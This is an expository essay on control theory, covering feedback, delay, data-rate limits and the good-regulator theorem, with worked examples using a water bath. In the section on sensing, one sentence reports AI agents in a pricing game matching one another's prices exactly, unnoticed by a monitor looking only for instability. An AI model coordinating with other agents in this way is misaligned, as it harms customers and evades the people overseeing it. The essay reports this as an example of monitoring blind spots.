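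### Removing a constant disturbance

The regulator can exploit a constant disturbance even more fully, but not if it responds only to the current error. Suppose a patch of sunlight adds 0.1 °C to the bath in every round, with no other shocks. With a gain of 1, the heater removes each 0.1 °C just as the sun adds another, so the water stays 0.1 °C too warm. With a gain of 0.5, it stays 0.2 °C too warm. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), which applies control theory to the internal states of language models, explains why the error persists. A regulator of this kind takes no action when the error is zero, so nothing would then offset the disturbance.

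Giving the heater a memory of past deviations fixes this. Suppose it also responds to a quarter of the sum of all earlier deviations. Starting from zero, the deviation is 0.1, 0.1, 0.075, 0.05 and about 0.03 °C over the first five rounds, and about 0.002 °C by the tenth. The sum keeps changing as long as there is any deviation, so the system can settle only when the deviation is zero. By then, the heater's response to the sum is enough to offset the sun's heat by itself.

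Engineers call this integral feedback. According to *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks* (2014), it keeps the system at its target despite constant disturbances, whatever the system's parameters, as long as the system remains stable. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how strong the sun is. This is consistent with Conant's result, because a constant disturbance supplies no new information once the regulator has adjusted to it.

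With the same settings but random, independent shocks, memory raises the long-run variance from s² to about 1.19s², because the heater keeps responding to old shocks that won't recur. An owner has to judge whether steady or random pressures are the greater danger.

### Hunt and stick

So far the heater has pushed in the right direction because somebody designed it to. If it pushed equally hard in the wrong direction, each deviation would double in the next round. Like the skidding driver who always steers the wrong way, the heater couldn't be fixed by more information alone. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) describes two controllers that score identically on every information measure in the paper, though one corrects a disturbance and the other does the reverse.

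When the right response is unknown, a regulator can try one response after another until one works, and then stop. Most people call this trial and error, but Ashby thought the name misleading because there are many trials and what matters is the success at the end. He preferred "hunt and stick". Flypaper regulates the number of flies loose in a room by this method, because each fly wanders until it lands on the paper and stays there. In the same way, a golfer looking for a lost ball may wander over the rough until he comes across it. A rat with brain damage so severe that it remembers nothing of a maze can still keep itself alive if it stops to eat when it happens on food.

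Hunting takes time, on average 1/*p* tries if each try has a probability *p* of success. Ashby gives the example of finding one card in a shuffled pack of 52. Turning the cards over in order takes 26.5 tries on average, but drawing one at random, putting it back and reshuffling each time takes 52.

Information about the size of the error can shorten a search much more. In the children's game "Hot or Cold", a player looks for a hidden object while a friend says whether he is getting warmer or colder. If there are 64 equally likely hiding places, a player who searches at random, with no help and no memory of where he has looked, needs 64 tries on average. If he can use each reply to rule out half the remaining places, he needs only six replies.

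Two coupled systems can be at rest together only if each is at rest in the conditions that the other provides. Ashby uses this fact to build a machine that hunts and sticks. He gives the regulator no resting state while the outcome is bad and lets it rest in any state while the outcome is good, so the combined system can never settle in a bad state. In his terms, the regulator has a veto over the environment's states of rest.

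Ashby had already built a machine of this kind, the homeostat, in 1948. It had four units, each with a magnetic needle whose position affected the other needles through electrical connections. Four switches with 25 positions each determined the strength of those connections, giving 390,625 combinations. The acceptable outcome was for all four needles to be stable near the centre, and a relay kept moving the switches to new settings until they were. Ashby took the values on the switches from a published table of random numbers, so he hadn't worked out in advance which settings would succeed. If an experimenter changed an input so that the current setting no longer worked, the search began again.

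He called this property ultrastability. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, describes it as feedback on two levels. On the first level, the needles act on one another and may return to the centre after a push. If they do not, the relay on the second level changes how they act on one another.

The homeostat had no explicit theory of the disturbance, although a successful regulator may still have to contain a model in some sense. Ashby still had to decide what counted as a good outcome and supply a range of settings, at least one of which worked. The needles also had to withstand swinging to their limits repeatedly. A heater that searched this way could kill a cell culture long before it found the right setting.

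### Is error control inferior?

Conant and Ashby call error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". They can demonstrate only that error control always leaves some variation in the outcome, while cause control need not. They add that higher organisms have evolved towards using information about causes. This may well be true, but it does not follow from the mathematics.

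Cause control can be perfect only in principle, because the regulator has to detect each disturbance in time, know how it will affect the outcome and have a suitable response ready. *Regulation Theory* (2016), a lecture on control engineering, explains that an anticipatory controller would ideally be the exact inverse of the system it controls. Uncertainty and unmodelled behaviour rule this out in practice, so engineers also need feedback.

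In the bath, even excellent forecasts can fail without feedback. Suppose the forecasts leave only 1 per cent of the shocks' variance unpredicted, and their errors are independent. If the heater cancels the predicted part but does not respond to the thermometer, the errors accumulate. After 100 rounds the temperature's variance is s², the same as error control achieves without forecasts, and after 1,000 rounds it is 10s². If the heater also corrects each deviation, the variance stays at 0.01s². The case for feedback would be weaker in a bath that returned to the right temperature by itself, because the errors would not accumulate.

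Robots commonly use both methods. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a robot can calculate in advance the torques that a movement should need, and feedback then corrects the remaining errors from friction, contact and inaccurate parameters. The cow's reserve has the same role as this feedback when cold reaches its blood without the skin detecting it first.

Error control's greatest advantage is that it doesn't need a list of causes. A thermostat can respond to a disturbance its designer never imagined, as long as the disturbance changes the water's temperature. A lookout told to watch for cold flasks would miss a hot one. Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, argues that a control system usually senses only the combined effect of the disturbance and its own action, not the external cause. The law of requisite variety still applies to the responses, so the heater needs enough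 settings to offset whatever deviations arise, but it doesn't need a separate detector for each possible cause.

Conant and Ashby are therefore right that cause control is better for disturbances that a regulator can foresee and detect in time. It isn't better for the rest, because it can't respond to a cause that nobody has identified. A rule that forbids the known ways for AI agents to jam a queue may prevent those failures completely, but somebody still has to check whether the queue is moving, in case it jams in another way.

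### What error control needs

Error control can be relied on only when the error is visible, graded, survivable and correctable.

A regulator can detect an error only if it shows up in something the regulator measures. Chin and colleagues list several ways sensing can fail, including bias, readings that are too coarse and indicators that lag behind events. Random measurement errors also make regulation worse. If the errors in the bath's thermometer have the same variance as the shocks, a gain of 1 leaves a variance of 2s², because the heater also responds to false readings. The best gain is then about 0.62, which leaves 1.62s². The regulator may also measure the wrong thing. In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny, so an overseer looking only for unstable prices would have found nothing wrong.

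A graded error starts small and grows, so the regulator gets a warning while there is still time to act. Thirst is graded, but a cat's attack hardly is, so the mouse has to run before the claws strike. A designer can sometimes get an earlier warning by measuring something that changes sooner, such as the air temperature in the incubator, which changes before the temperature of the eggs.

The system also has to survive the errors that occur while the regulator is responding. With shocks of 0.2 °C and a gain of 1, the bath leaves its range about once every 80 rounds, or about 18 times a day if a round lasts a minute. That may be fine for warming bottles, but not for cells that a single excursion would kill. Changing the gain won't help, because 1 is the best value, so the owner needs insulation or some way to anticipate the shocks. Hunting requires even more tolerance, since a regulator may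 pass through many bad states before it finds a good one.

Finally, a regulator can correct an error only if it has a response that can reverse it. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* separates each disturbance into a part that the controller's actions can offset and a part that they can't, and memory removes only the first part. The response must also be strong enough to offset the disturbance. If the bath loses at most 0.1 °C a round with the heater off, and the sun adds 0.15 °C, the water will overheat however accurate the thermometer is. Returning the water to 36.5 °C also won't revive a culture that has already died.

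## Delay, speed and the flow of information in a feedback loop

So far, the water bath's heater has responded to each thermometer reading within the same round. Suppose the readings now take *d* rounds to reach it. The deviation then follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−d) + w(t)

where x is the deviation, g the gain and w the random shock, as before. With no delay, the best gain is 1 and the bath is stable at any gain between 0 and 2. With a delay, even a gain of 1 can be too strong.

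### Why a late regulator has to be gentler

Suppose a splash of hot water leaves the bath 1 °C too warm, no other shocks follow, and the heater acts one round late with a gain of 1. In the next round the water is still 1 °C too warm, because the first reading has not yet reached the heater. The heater then lowers the temperature by 1 °C, which brings the water to the target. But a second reading of 1 °C is already on its way, so the heater takes off another degree and the water becomes 1 °C too cold. The deviations run 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and repeat forever.

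If the delay is two rounds, the same gain makes the swings grow, and by the tenth round the water is 4 °C too warm. A lower gain avoids this. With a delay of one round and a gain of 0.25, the deviations are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31 and 0.19, and they keep shrinking without overshooting.

Without further shocks, the deviation dies away if and only if the gain is above 0 and below 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)), where d is the delay in steps. Matsunaga (1999) gives this result in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0* and credits it to earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis.

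| Delay (rounds) | Gain must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

For long delays, the limit on the gain is close to π/(2d+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the limit. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (2021) gives the equivalent limit for a system that changes continuously, where the gain must be below π/(2τ) for a delay of τ. It also shows that a single gain minimises the variance. In the bath with a one-round delay, that gain is about 0.47 and the long-run variance is 2.39s², where s² is the variance of one shock. The variance is 5.82s² at a gain of 0.1, because the heater corrects too little, and 7.28s² at a gain of 0.9, because the heater keeps overshooting.

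These formulas measure delay in rounds, so the same response time is a longer delay in a faster system. An operator who takes ten minutes to respond is 10 rounds late in a system that changes every minute and 600 rounds late in one that changes every second. In the second case the limit on the gain is about 0.0026, so the operator can safely correct only about 0.26 per cent of the deviation in each round.

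### The best that any regulator can do

The heater overshot because it did not account for corrections it had already made. A better regulator starts from the latest reading, adds the effect of every response it has made since, and corrects only what remains. The error then comes only from the d+1 shocks that have struck since that reading, counting the one that arrives during the current round, and their variances add up to (d+1)s².

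No rule can do better, for the same reason as without delay. With a one-round delay, the minimum is 2s², compared with 2.39s² for the best fixed gain. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) derives the same pattern for a broader class of systems. Under the best possible control, the error is a weighted sum of the latest *d*+1 shocks, so errors more than *d* rounds apart are uncorrelated. The book suggests using this to test controllers in practice. If errors more than *d* rounds apart are correlated, the controller is leaving a predictable part of the error uncorrected.

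With shocks of 0.2 °C and a range of 36 to 37 °C, the bath water goes out of range about once in 80 rounds if the heater responds promptly. With the best possible heater responding one round late, the water goes out of range about once in 13 rounds, and with a delay of three rounds, about once in five.

Delay does far more damage in a system where deviations grow by themselves. Suppose each deviation becomes *a* times as large every round unless the regulator acts. A shock that struck one round before the latest one has then grown by a factor of *a*, the shock before that by a², and so on. The smallest possible variance is

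s²(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2d))

| Growth per round (a) | No delay | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | s² | 1.25s² | 1.31s² | 1.33s² |
| 1 | s² | 2s² | 3s² | 4s² |
| 2 | s² | 5s² | 21s² | 85s² |

In the bottom right-hand corner, the typical error is about nine times the size of a typical shock, even though the regulator makes no mistakes. Errors are much smaller in the top row, mostly because the system there halves its own deviations every round. Its mean squared error would settle at 1.33s² without a regulator, so a regulator that acts three rounds late contributes almost nothing.

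### Speed against the number of responses

Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, put delay and variety into one formula. They use the same model as the drifting bath (a = 1) but assume that no shock exceeds a fixed size, and they look for the smallest deviation that a regulator can guarantee never to exceed. If the regulator has M different responses, and the largest shock counts as 1, the answer is

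(d + 1) + 1/(M − 1)

| Delay | 2 responses | 4 responses | 16 responses | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| 1 round | 3 | 2.33 | 2.07 | 2 |
| 3 rounds | 5 | 4.33 | 4.07 | 4 |

A heater with two settings and no delay does exactly as well as one with unlimited settings that acts one round late. Going from two settings to four helps a good deal, but going from 16 to an unlimited number improves the guarantee by only 0.07, while each round of delay worsens it by 1. Ashby's law concerns the number of available responses and assumes that they arrive in time, but here the delay adds an error that more variety cannot remove.

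Nakahira and colleagues tested the idea on four people who used a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a winding trail. In some runs the software delayed the wheel's effect or showed more of the trail in advance. In others it rounded off the wheel's movements, so that the driver had fewer distinct responses. When the software did both, the error was roughly the sum of the errors each had caused separately, after allowing for the drivers' own internal error. Four people are too few to establish exact figures, but the result supports the formula, in which the errors from delay and from limited responses add together.

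Reaching for a target follows a similar pattern. A companion paper, *Fitts' Law for speed-accuracy trade-off describes a diversity-enabled sweet spot* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019), shows that the worst-case reaching time is at least the delay plus log₂(2 × distance ÷ width) divided by the data rate. A target 1 cm wide and up to 16 cm away requires 5 bits, which take half a second at 10 bits a second. Doubling the data rate saves a quarter of a second, but the delay must still be added.

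Increasing speed often reduces detail, because both draw on the same resources. A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick fibres, which are fast, or many thin ones, which together carry more information. The nerve from the balance organs of the inner ear has about 20,000 fibres, and the reflex it serves moves the eyes within about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million thinner fibres, and visual tracking takes about 100 milliseconds. The difference is easy to observe, because a hand waved in front of a still head starts to blur at one or two cycles a second, whereas a still hand seen from a shaking head blurs only above about 20 cycles a second.

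Whether a signal's speed or its detail matters more depends on how much warning the regulator gets. A slow, detailed signal does no harm if the warning comes early enough for the response to be ready in time. Without warning, delay causes most of the error, so a quick, crude signal is better. An error-controlled regulator has no warning by definition, so speed usually matters more for it than for a cause-controlled one.

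### The data-rate theorem

In the drifting bath, two settings are enough to keep the water within some limit. But if deviations grow on their own, having too few settings can make regulation impossible.

Suppose a regulator knows that the deviation lies somewhere in an interval. Over the next round, growth makes that interval *a* times as wide. A message that distinguishes M cases can narrow it by a factor of M, so the uncertainty shrinks only if M is greater than *a*. With a = 2 and no delay, a heater with two settings fails because each message only undoes the latest doubling while new shocks keep arriving. Three settings can keep the deviation within three times the largest shock, and four can keep it within twice that shock.

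Control theorists call the general result the data-rate theorem. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) gives its simplest form: a regulator can keep an unstable system with one variable within bounds if and only if it receives more than log₂|a| bits per round, where |a| is the factor by which a deviation grows each round. A system with several variables may have several independent patterns of growth, called unstable modes, and the regulator must then receive more than the sum of the thresholds for each mode. If one mode doubles each round and another quadruples, the regulator needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per round. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general versions, and Nair and Evans with one for systems subject to continual random noise.

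Ashby's law compares the regulator's variety with that of the disturbances. The data-rate theorem shows that an unstable system also generates variety internally. Even without further disturbances, the regulator's small initial uncertainty about the system's state would grow by log₂|a| bits every round. Modes that die away by themselves don't add to the data rate needed to keep the system within bounds, so a system with a thousand variables and one unstable mode needs no higher data rate than a system that consists of that mode alone.

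In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024), delay does not change this threshold for stabilising the system, but the remaining deviation grows rapidly with delay when *a* is greater than 1. The analysis places no limit on the strength of the response, whereas a real heater has limited power. With *a* = 2 and a delay of three rounds, a shock of 0.1 °C has grown to a deviation of 0.8 °C by the time the first response takes effect. If the heater can't offset a deviation that large, the temperature is already out of control.

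### What one bit of measurement can achieve

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put an upper limit on what feedback can contribute. Let ΔH_open be the largest reduction in the system's entropy that a controller could achieve without looking at the system, and ΔH_closed the reduction it achieves when it does look. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, meaning the number of bits that either one reveals about the other. Then

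ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Each bit of measurement can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what blind action could remove.

Their simplest example works like a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, with a controller that can only flip the switch or leave it alone. If the controller does not look, the lamp's state remains uncertain by 1 bit whatever it does. If it looks first, it can ensure that the lamp ends up off, using 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. If it misreads the lamp one time in a hundred, it gets 0.919 bits from each look and 0.081 bits of uncertainty remain, the same figures as for Shannon's noisy line. A controller with a button that always turns the lamp off would not need to look.

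The button corresponds to K, the buffering term in Ashby's inequality, and the mutual information corresponds to his H(R) − H(R|D), the part of the regulator's variety that depends on the disturbance. The two limits have much the same form, but Touchette and Lloyd's version adds the case where ΔH_open is negative because every available action makes the system less certain. They apply it to a chaotic equation in which small uncertainties stretch by an average factor of 2^λ each round. If the controller acts without measuring, uncertainty grows by at least λ bits a round, where λ is the smallest stretching rate available to it. It must therefore measure at least λ bits a round to keep uncertainty from growing. For a system that doubles every deviation, λ is 1 bit, which agrees with the data-rate theorem.

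A measurement helps regulation only if the response depends on it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* describes "feedback blindness", the tendency of language models to repeat an earlier plan without taking in the result of the tool they have just used. Such an agent receives the result, but its next action would have been the same without it, so the result removes no entropy.

Touchette and Lloyd point out that low entropy is only part of good control, since a steady outcome can still be the wrong one. Entropy also doesn't measure the size of an error. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a more general class of cost functions.

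### Friedman's condition

Economic policy takes effect after long delays, because officials have to notice a downturn, agree on a response and wait for it to work. In his 1951 essay "The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability", the economist Milton Friedman worked out the conditions under which such a policy steadies an economy.

Let X be the fluctuation in national income that would have occurred without the policy, and Y the policy's effect. Their standard deviations are σ_X and σ_Y, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance of income under the policy is

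σ_X² + σ_Y² + 2ρσ_Xσ_Y

This is smaller than σ_X² only if

ρ < −σ_Y/(2σ_X)

A policy whose effects are as large as the original fluctuation therefore needs a correlation below −0.5 to help, so being right slightly more often than wrong isn't enough. A policy half as strong needs a correlation below −0.25.

The effect of timing is easiest to see in a regular cycle. Suppose income rises and falls smoothly every five years, and the policy's effect mirrors that cycle but arrives late. At full strength, the policy steadies income only if it is less than ten months late, a sixth of a cycle. At half strength, the limit is between 12 and 13 months. If the policy is more than 15 months late, a quarter of a cycle, it makes income less steady at any strength. At exactly ten months late, a full-strength policy leaves the variance of income unchanged while a half-strength one removes a quarter of it,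 so a later response has to be gentler, as with the heater.

The Future of Freedom Foundation, an American libertarian organisation, credits the essay with showing that short-run activist policies were likely to make the economy less stable. The inequality gives only the accuracy that a policy of a given strength needs, so that conclusion also requires evidence about whether actual policies are that accurate.

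### When the system is not linear or not known

Most of these calculations assume that the system is linear, meaning that a deviation twice as large develops in the same way at twice the size. Few real systems are linear over their whole range, since heaters reach full power and panics start suddenly. The data-rate theorem still holds locally. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, the minimum data rate needed to hold a nonlinear system at a resting point is the same as for its linear approximation there. Keeping the system within a wider region, or bringing it back from any starting state, is a fundamentally different problem.

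The calculations also assume that the designer knows how the system will respond, and delay makes errors in that assumption more dangerous. Suppose a designer chooses a gain of 0.5 but has underestimated the heater's power. With no delay, the heater could be almost four times as powerful as the designer thinks without making the bath unstable. With a delay of two rounds, 24 per cent more power than expected would make it unstable.

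*Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) describes a way to stabilise a system over a channel with a limited data rate, even when the system grows unpredictably. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) finds that delays spread around an average are less destabilising than a single fixed delay. In the bath, if half of each correction arrives at once and half arrives two rounds late, the average delay is one round and the limit on the gain is 2. If every correction arrives exactly one round late, the limit is 1.

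Other results don't depend on linearity. No rule can respond to a shock before information about it arrives, so (d+1)s² is the minimum in the drifting bath for nonlinear rules too. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* applies its entropy limit to both linear and nonlinear systems.

Friedman's condition assumes even less, because the effect of a policy is by definition the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. If a policy offset every fluctuation perfectly, income would be flat, and an analyst would find no relationship between the policy and income.

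## The good-regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby claimed in the title of their 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. For example, the best heater for a bath whose temperature readings are delayed records the corrections it has already made and predicts their effect on the water, so it contains a small model of the bath.

Engineers often built a model before trying to regulate something complicated, such as the air traffic round a large airport, but they couldn't be sure that the model was worth the trouble. Conant and Ashby thought their theorem showed that a model was necessary. They argued that the brain must also model its surroundings, because it regulates its owner's chances of survival. According to *On Conant and Ashby's "Good Regulator Theorem"* (2021), people usually take the theorem as a strong argument that AI needs model-based techniques,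 in which a system learns how its surroundings behave and uses that knowledge to choose its actions.

The paper's proof supports a much narrower claim than its title.

### What the paper proves

The proof concerns one round of a game much like Ashby's table game. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which a fixed table determines from S and R. Each state has a fixed probability. The regulator sees the state before it responds, so it is cause-controlled. It may respond differently to the same state on different occasions.

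Conant and Ashby begin with a definition of success close to Ashby's acceptable set. A hunter firing at a passing pheasant regulates well if the shot hits the bird whatever its angle, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture. For the proof, however, they define a regulator as successful if H(Z), the entropy of the outcome, is as low as any regulator could make it.

Conant and Ashby find it harder to define a model. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is plainly a model, and so is a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights. A map of an underground railway that gets only the connections right probably counts too, and they find no natural point at which such examples stop being models. They concede that a writer could seemingly make their title true by choosing a suitable definition. They choose a weak one, under which a regulator is a model of the system if its response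 is a function of the system's state, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way.

The theorem is that, among the regulators that minimize H(Z), a simplest one has exactly one response to each state.

Most of the proof is devoted to a lemma, which states that in any given state, all the responses a successful regulator might make must lead to the same outcome. In the earlier three-row game, with the rows equally likely, R gets *a* from row 1 by playing β and from row 2 by playing α. In row 3, γ gives *a* and β gives *b*. If R plays γ in row 3 40 per cent of the time and β 60 per cent, the overall outcome is *a* in 80 per cent of rounds and *b* in 20 per cent, so the entropy H(Z) is 0.72 bits. If R plays γ there 70 per cent of the time, the split becomes 90 to 10 and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If R always plays γ there, the entropy is zero.

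The same shift works in general. Suppose a regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂ in the same state. Moving a little probability from the outcome that is less likely overall to the other makes the overall distribution more uneven, which lowers its entropy. If the two are equally likely, a move in either direction lowers it. So a regulator that mixes two outcomes in the same state can't be producing the lowest possible outcome entropy.

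The last step deals with regulators that vary their response to the same state without changing the outcome. If two heater settings have the same effect when the water is cold, the regulator might choose between them at random. Always using one of them leaves every outcome unchanged. Fixing one response for each state in this way makes the regulator's behaviour a function of the state, which completes the proof.

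The coin-tossing regulator is as successful as the one that replaces it, so the word "every" in the title is wrong. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators exist and call them unnecessarily complex. Their abstract also describes a good regulator as isomorphic with the system, which usually means a one-to-one match, but a function can assign the same response to many states.

### A regulator that ignores the system

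Suppose a wine merchant's cellar has a vent with three positions, and the temperature in °C depends on the vent and the weather as follows.

| Weather | Open | Half open | Shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Mild | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Cold | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Keeping the vent shut gives 12 °C in all weathers, so H(Z) is zero. No other rule does as well, because 12 is the only temperature available in every row. The theorem holds, since the response is a function of the weather, but the function is constant, so watching the vent would reveal nothing about the weather. A permanently blocked opening would be as much a model of the weather as this vent is.

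Because the proof replaces the acceptable set with entropy, it measures how much the outcome varies but not whether the outcome is acceptable. Suppose that shutting the vent held the cellar at 30 °C instead of 12. H(Z) would still be zero, so this would count as perfect regulation even though the wine would spoil. Leaving the vent half open would keep the cellar between 8 and 16 °C, which the merchant might find acceptable, but it would count as worse because the temperature would vary.

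At the other extreme, Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that receives the system's state and returns it unchanged also counts as a model, however complicated the system is. The proof assumes the regulator sees the state directly, so it doesn't show that a regulator must reconstruct a system's variables and structure from incomplete evidence, as people who build models usually have to. Wentworth thinks the theorem's original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics.

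In 2016, the mathematician John Baez found that the paper used basic notation in unusual ways and didn't clearly state its hypotheses or conclusion, so he worked out what he thought the theorem should be. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main result "correct but trivial", which seems fair. The lemma about entropy is sound, but the problem is that the theorem counts any function as a model.

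### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages, first by letting the regulator see only evidence about the system. Suppose a gardener decides each evening whether to cover some seedlings. She can't know whether there will be frost, but the sky and a barometer help her estimate the chance. If two evenings have different skies but the same chance of frost, she faces the same decision problem on both. Unless she varies her decisions for no reason, she will decide the same way, so her decision depends only on the probabilities that the evidence supports, which statisticians call the posterior.

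Wentworth proved this for regulators that maximise the average value of the outcome but was unsure whether it held for those that minimise entropy. The entropy case is harder because the best choice in one situation depends on the choices made in others. If a regulator guarantees outcome *a* on half of all evenings and outcome *b* on the rest, each evening's outcome is predictable, but the year's outcomes still have an entropy of 1 bit.

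Harwood (2025) showed in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result holds anyway. If a regulator randomises between two responses to the same evidence, the overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions it would get by always choosing one or the other. The entropy of a mixture is never below the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, so at least one of the fixed choices gives an entropy no higher than randomising does. Harwood's proof also allows for chance in the outcome itself.

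Harwood points out that these results concern only behaviour. They show that a good regulator acts as if it had calculated the posterior. A gardener who covers the seedlings whenever the sky is clear may act this way without thinking about probabilities. One reader of Harwood's post objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything, and that the theorem doesn't apply to it because the thermostat measures the outcome. Harwood replied that the theorem was a toy model and that he was interested in it for the theory of agents, not for building better thermostats.

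To show that a regulator must store a model, Wentworth adds a memory and a goal that the regulator learns only later. Suppose the gardener leaves a note for a colleague, who will decide at night whether to cover a bed. There are three kinds of evening, with a 10, 30 or 60 per cent chance of frost. Covering a bed is worthwhile if the chance of frost exceeds the cost of covering it divided by the value of its plants. If that ratio is always 20 per cent, the note needs only 1 bit, to distinguish "cover" from "don't cover". But suppose the ratio is 20 per cent for one bed and 50 per cent for another, and the colleague finds out only at night which bed needs a decision. The note must then distinguish all three kinds of evening, because each calls for a different pair of decisions about the two beds.

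If the ratio could be anything, the shortest adequate note would have to give the exact chance of frost. It could leave out everything else about the sky. Wentworth's general result is that the stored information must match the posterior one to one under four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- It has to keep information from an earlier time until it decides.
- It stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
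- Later information can present so many different problems that any two different posteriors would lead to different decisions in at least one of them.

A model in this sense is much closer to what most people mean by the word. But the result applies to far fewer regulators, and it excludes the cellar vent, which needs no memory.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a theorem with a similar slogan, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. It concerns regulators that remove an error completely, even if the designer has slightly misjudged the system.

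The heater that responded to the sum of its past errors did this for the steady warming from a patch of sunlight. Suppose instead that the surroundings warm the bath by up to 0.1 °C a round and later cool it by as much, in a smooth cycle of 24 rounds. With the same settings, the water still swings by about 0.09 °C each way, because the sum stays constant when the error is zero and so can't keep offsetting a changing disturbance.

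The heater can do better if it contains a correct model of the shock cycle. In a smooth cycle of 24 rounds, each shock equals 1.93 times the previous shock, minus the shock before that. A heater that works out the last two shocks from the temperature record can use this rule to predict and cancel the next one. The deviation falls to zero after a few rounds, and it still dies away if the heater is slightly stronger than its designer believes. Francis and Wonham proved that every regulator that eliminates the deviation despite such errors must contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbance.

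*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) sets out their conditions. The system and the source of the disturbances must both be linear and follow rules that don't change over time. The regulator must remove the error completely for a specified class of disturbances, and must still do so for slightly different versions of the system. Extensions to nonlinear systems need more conditions and often hold only near a particular state.

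The regulator has to copy the source of the disturbances, not the system it regulates. In Ruffini's example of a heated house, the source includes the weather, the occupants and the schedule of desired temperatures. The designer has to know enough about the house and its heating to keep the loop stable, but the thermostat doesn't need a copy of them. The principle doesn't apply to a simple on/off thermostat, which lets the temperature cycle within a narrow band and so never removes the error completely.

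*The Internal Model Principle* explains a more abstract version by Wonham, which doesn't need linearity. This version assumes that the whole system is deterministic and that the controller receives no error signal while conditions are good, so it runs by itself. It also assumes that anyone who watched only the controller for long enough could work out the state of everything else. These assumptions imply that the controller runs in step with its environment, much as an accurate clock does with the sun. When a reader objected that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion, the paper's author largely agreed, adding that Wonham regards the assumptions as natural for real controllers.

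For an unpredictable system, the principle's most important condition is that the regulator removes the error completely. An error-controlled heater can't do this when the errors come from independent random shocks, so the principle doesn't require a heater that faces only such shocks to contain a model of them.

### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Researchers in artificial life have built many machines that do their tasks without any apparent model, which should be impossible if the title of the 1970 paper is right. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) resolve the conflict in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* by treating the model as part of an observer's description of the regulator.

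The regulator and its environment are modeled as two deterministic machines that affect each other step by step. An observer chooses which combined states of the two machines count as good. The regulator is good if there is some group of good states that the machines never leave once they are in it.

The observer can then use the group to attribute beliefs to the regulator. In each of its states, the regulator "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that occur alongside that state in the group. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on whenever the water is below 36.5 °C, which keeps the water between 36.3 and 36.7 °C. When the heater is on, the observer can say that the thermostat believes the water is between 36.3 and 36.5 °C. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with the sensor readings, like the beliefs of a person who knew how the environment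 worked but sometimes chose to forget details.

This theorem covers every regulator that is good in Virgo and colleagues' sense, even if it is not optimal or simple. But the beliefs that an observer attributes to the regulator may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes. A detective's beliefs change as she questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Virgo and colleagues think many systems of interest lie somewhere between the two. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must start by building a model.

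### Regulation as compression

Ruffini looks for evidence of a model in the outcome. He measures the complexity of a record by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, so a flat temperature record is simple and an irregular one is complex. Let Δ be the number of bits by which turning on the regulator shortens that program. Ruffini argues that if Δ is large, the regulator very probably carries information about the world, in the sense that knowing the regulator would shorten a description of the world. His main result is

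P(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^M × 2^(−Δ)

where W and R are the programs for the world and the regulator, x is the record with the regulator on, M is the number of bits that the two programs share, and C is a constant. The result doesn't assume linearity or perfect regulation. It does assume that the world and the regulator are deterministic, and that each extra bit in a program halves its probability before anyone has seen the record. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program in general, so Ruffini suggests estimating it with ordinary compression software.

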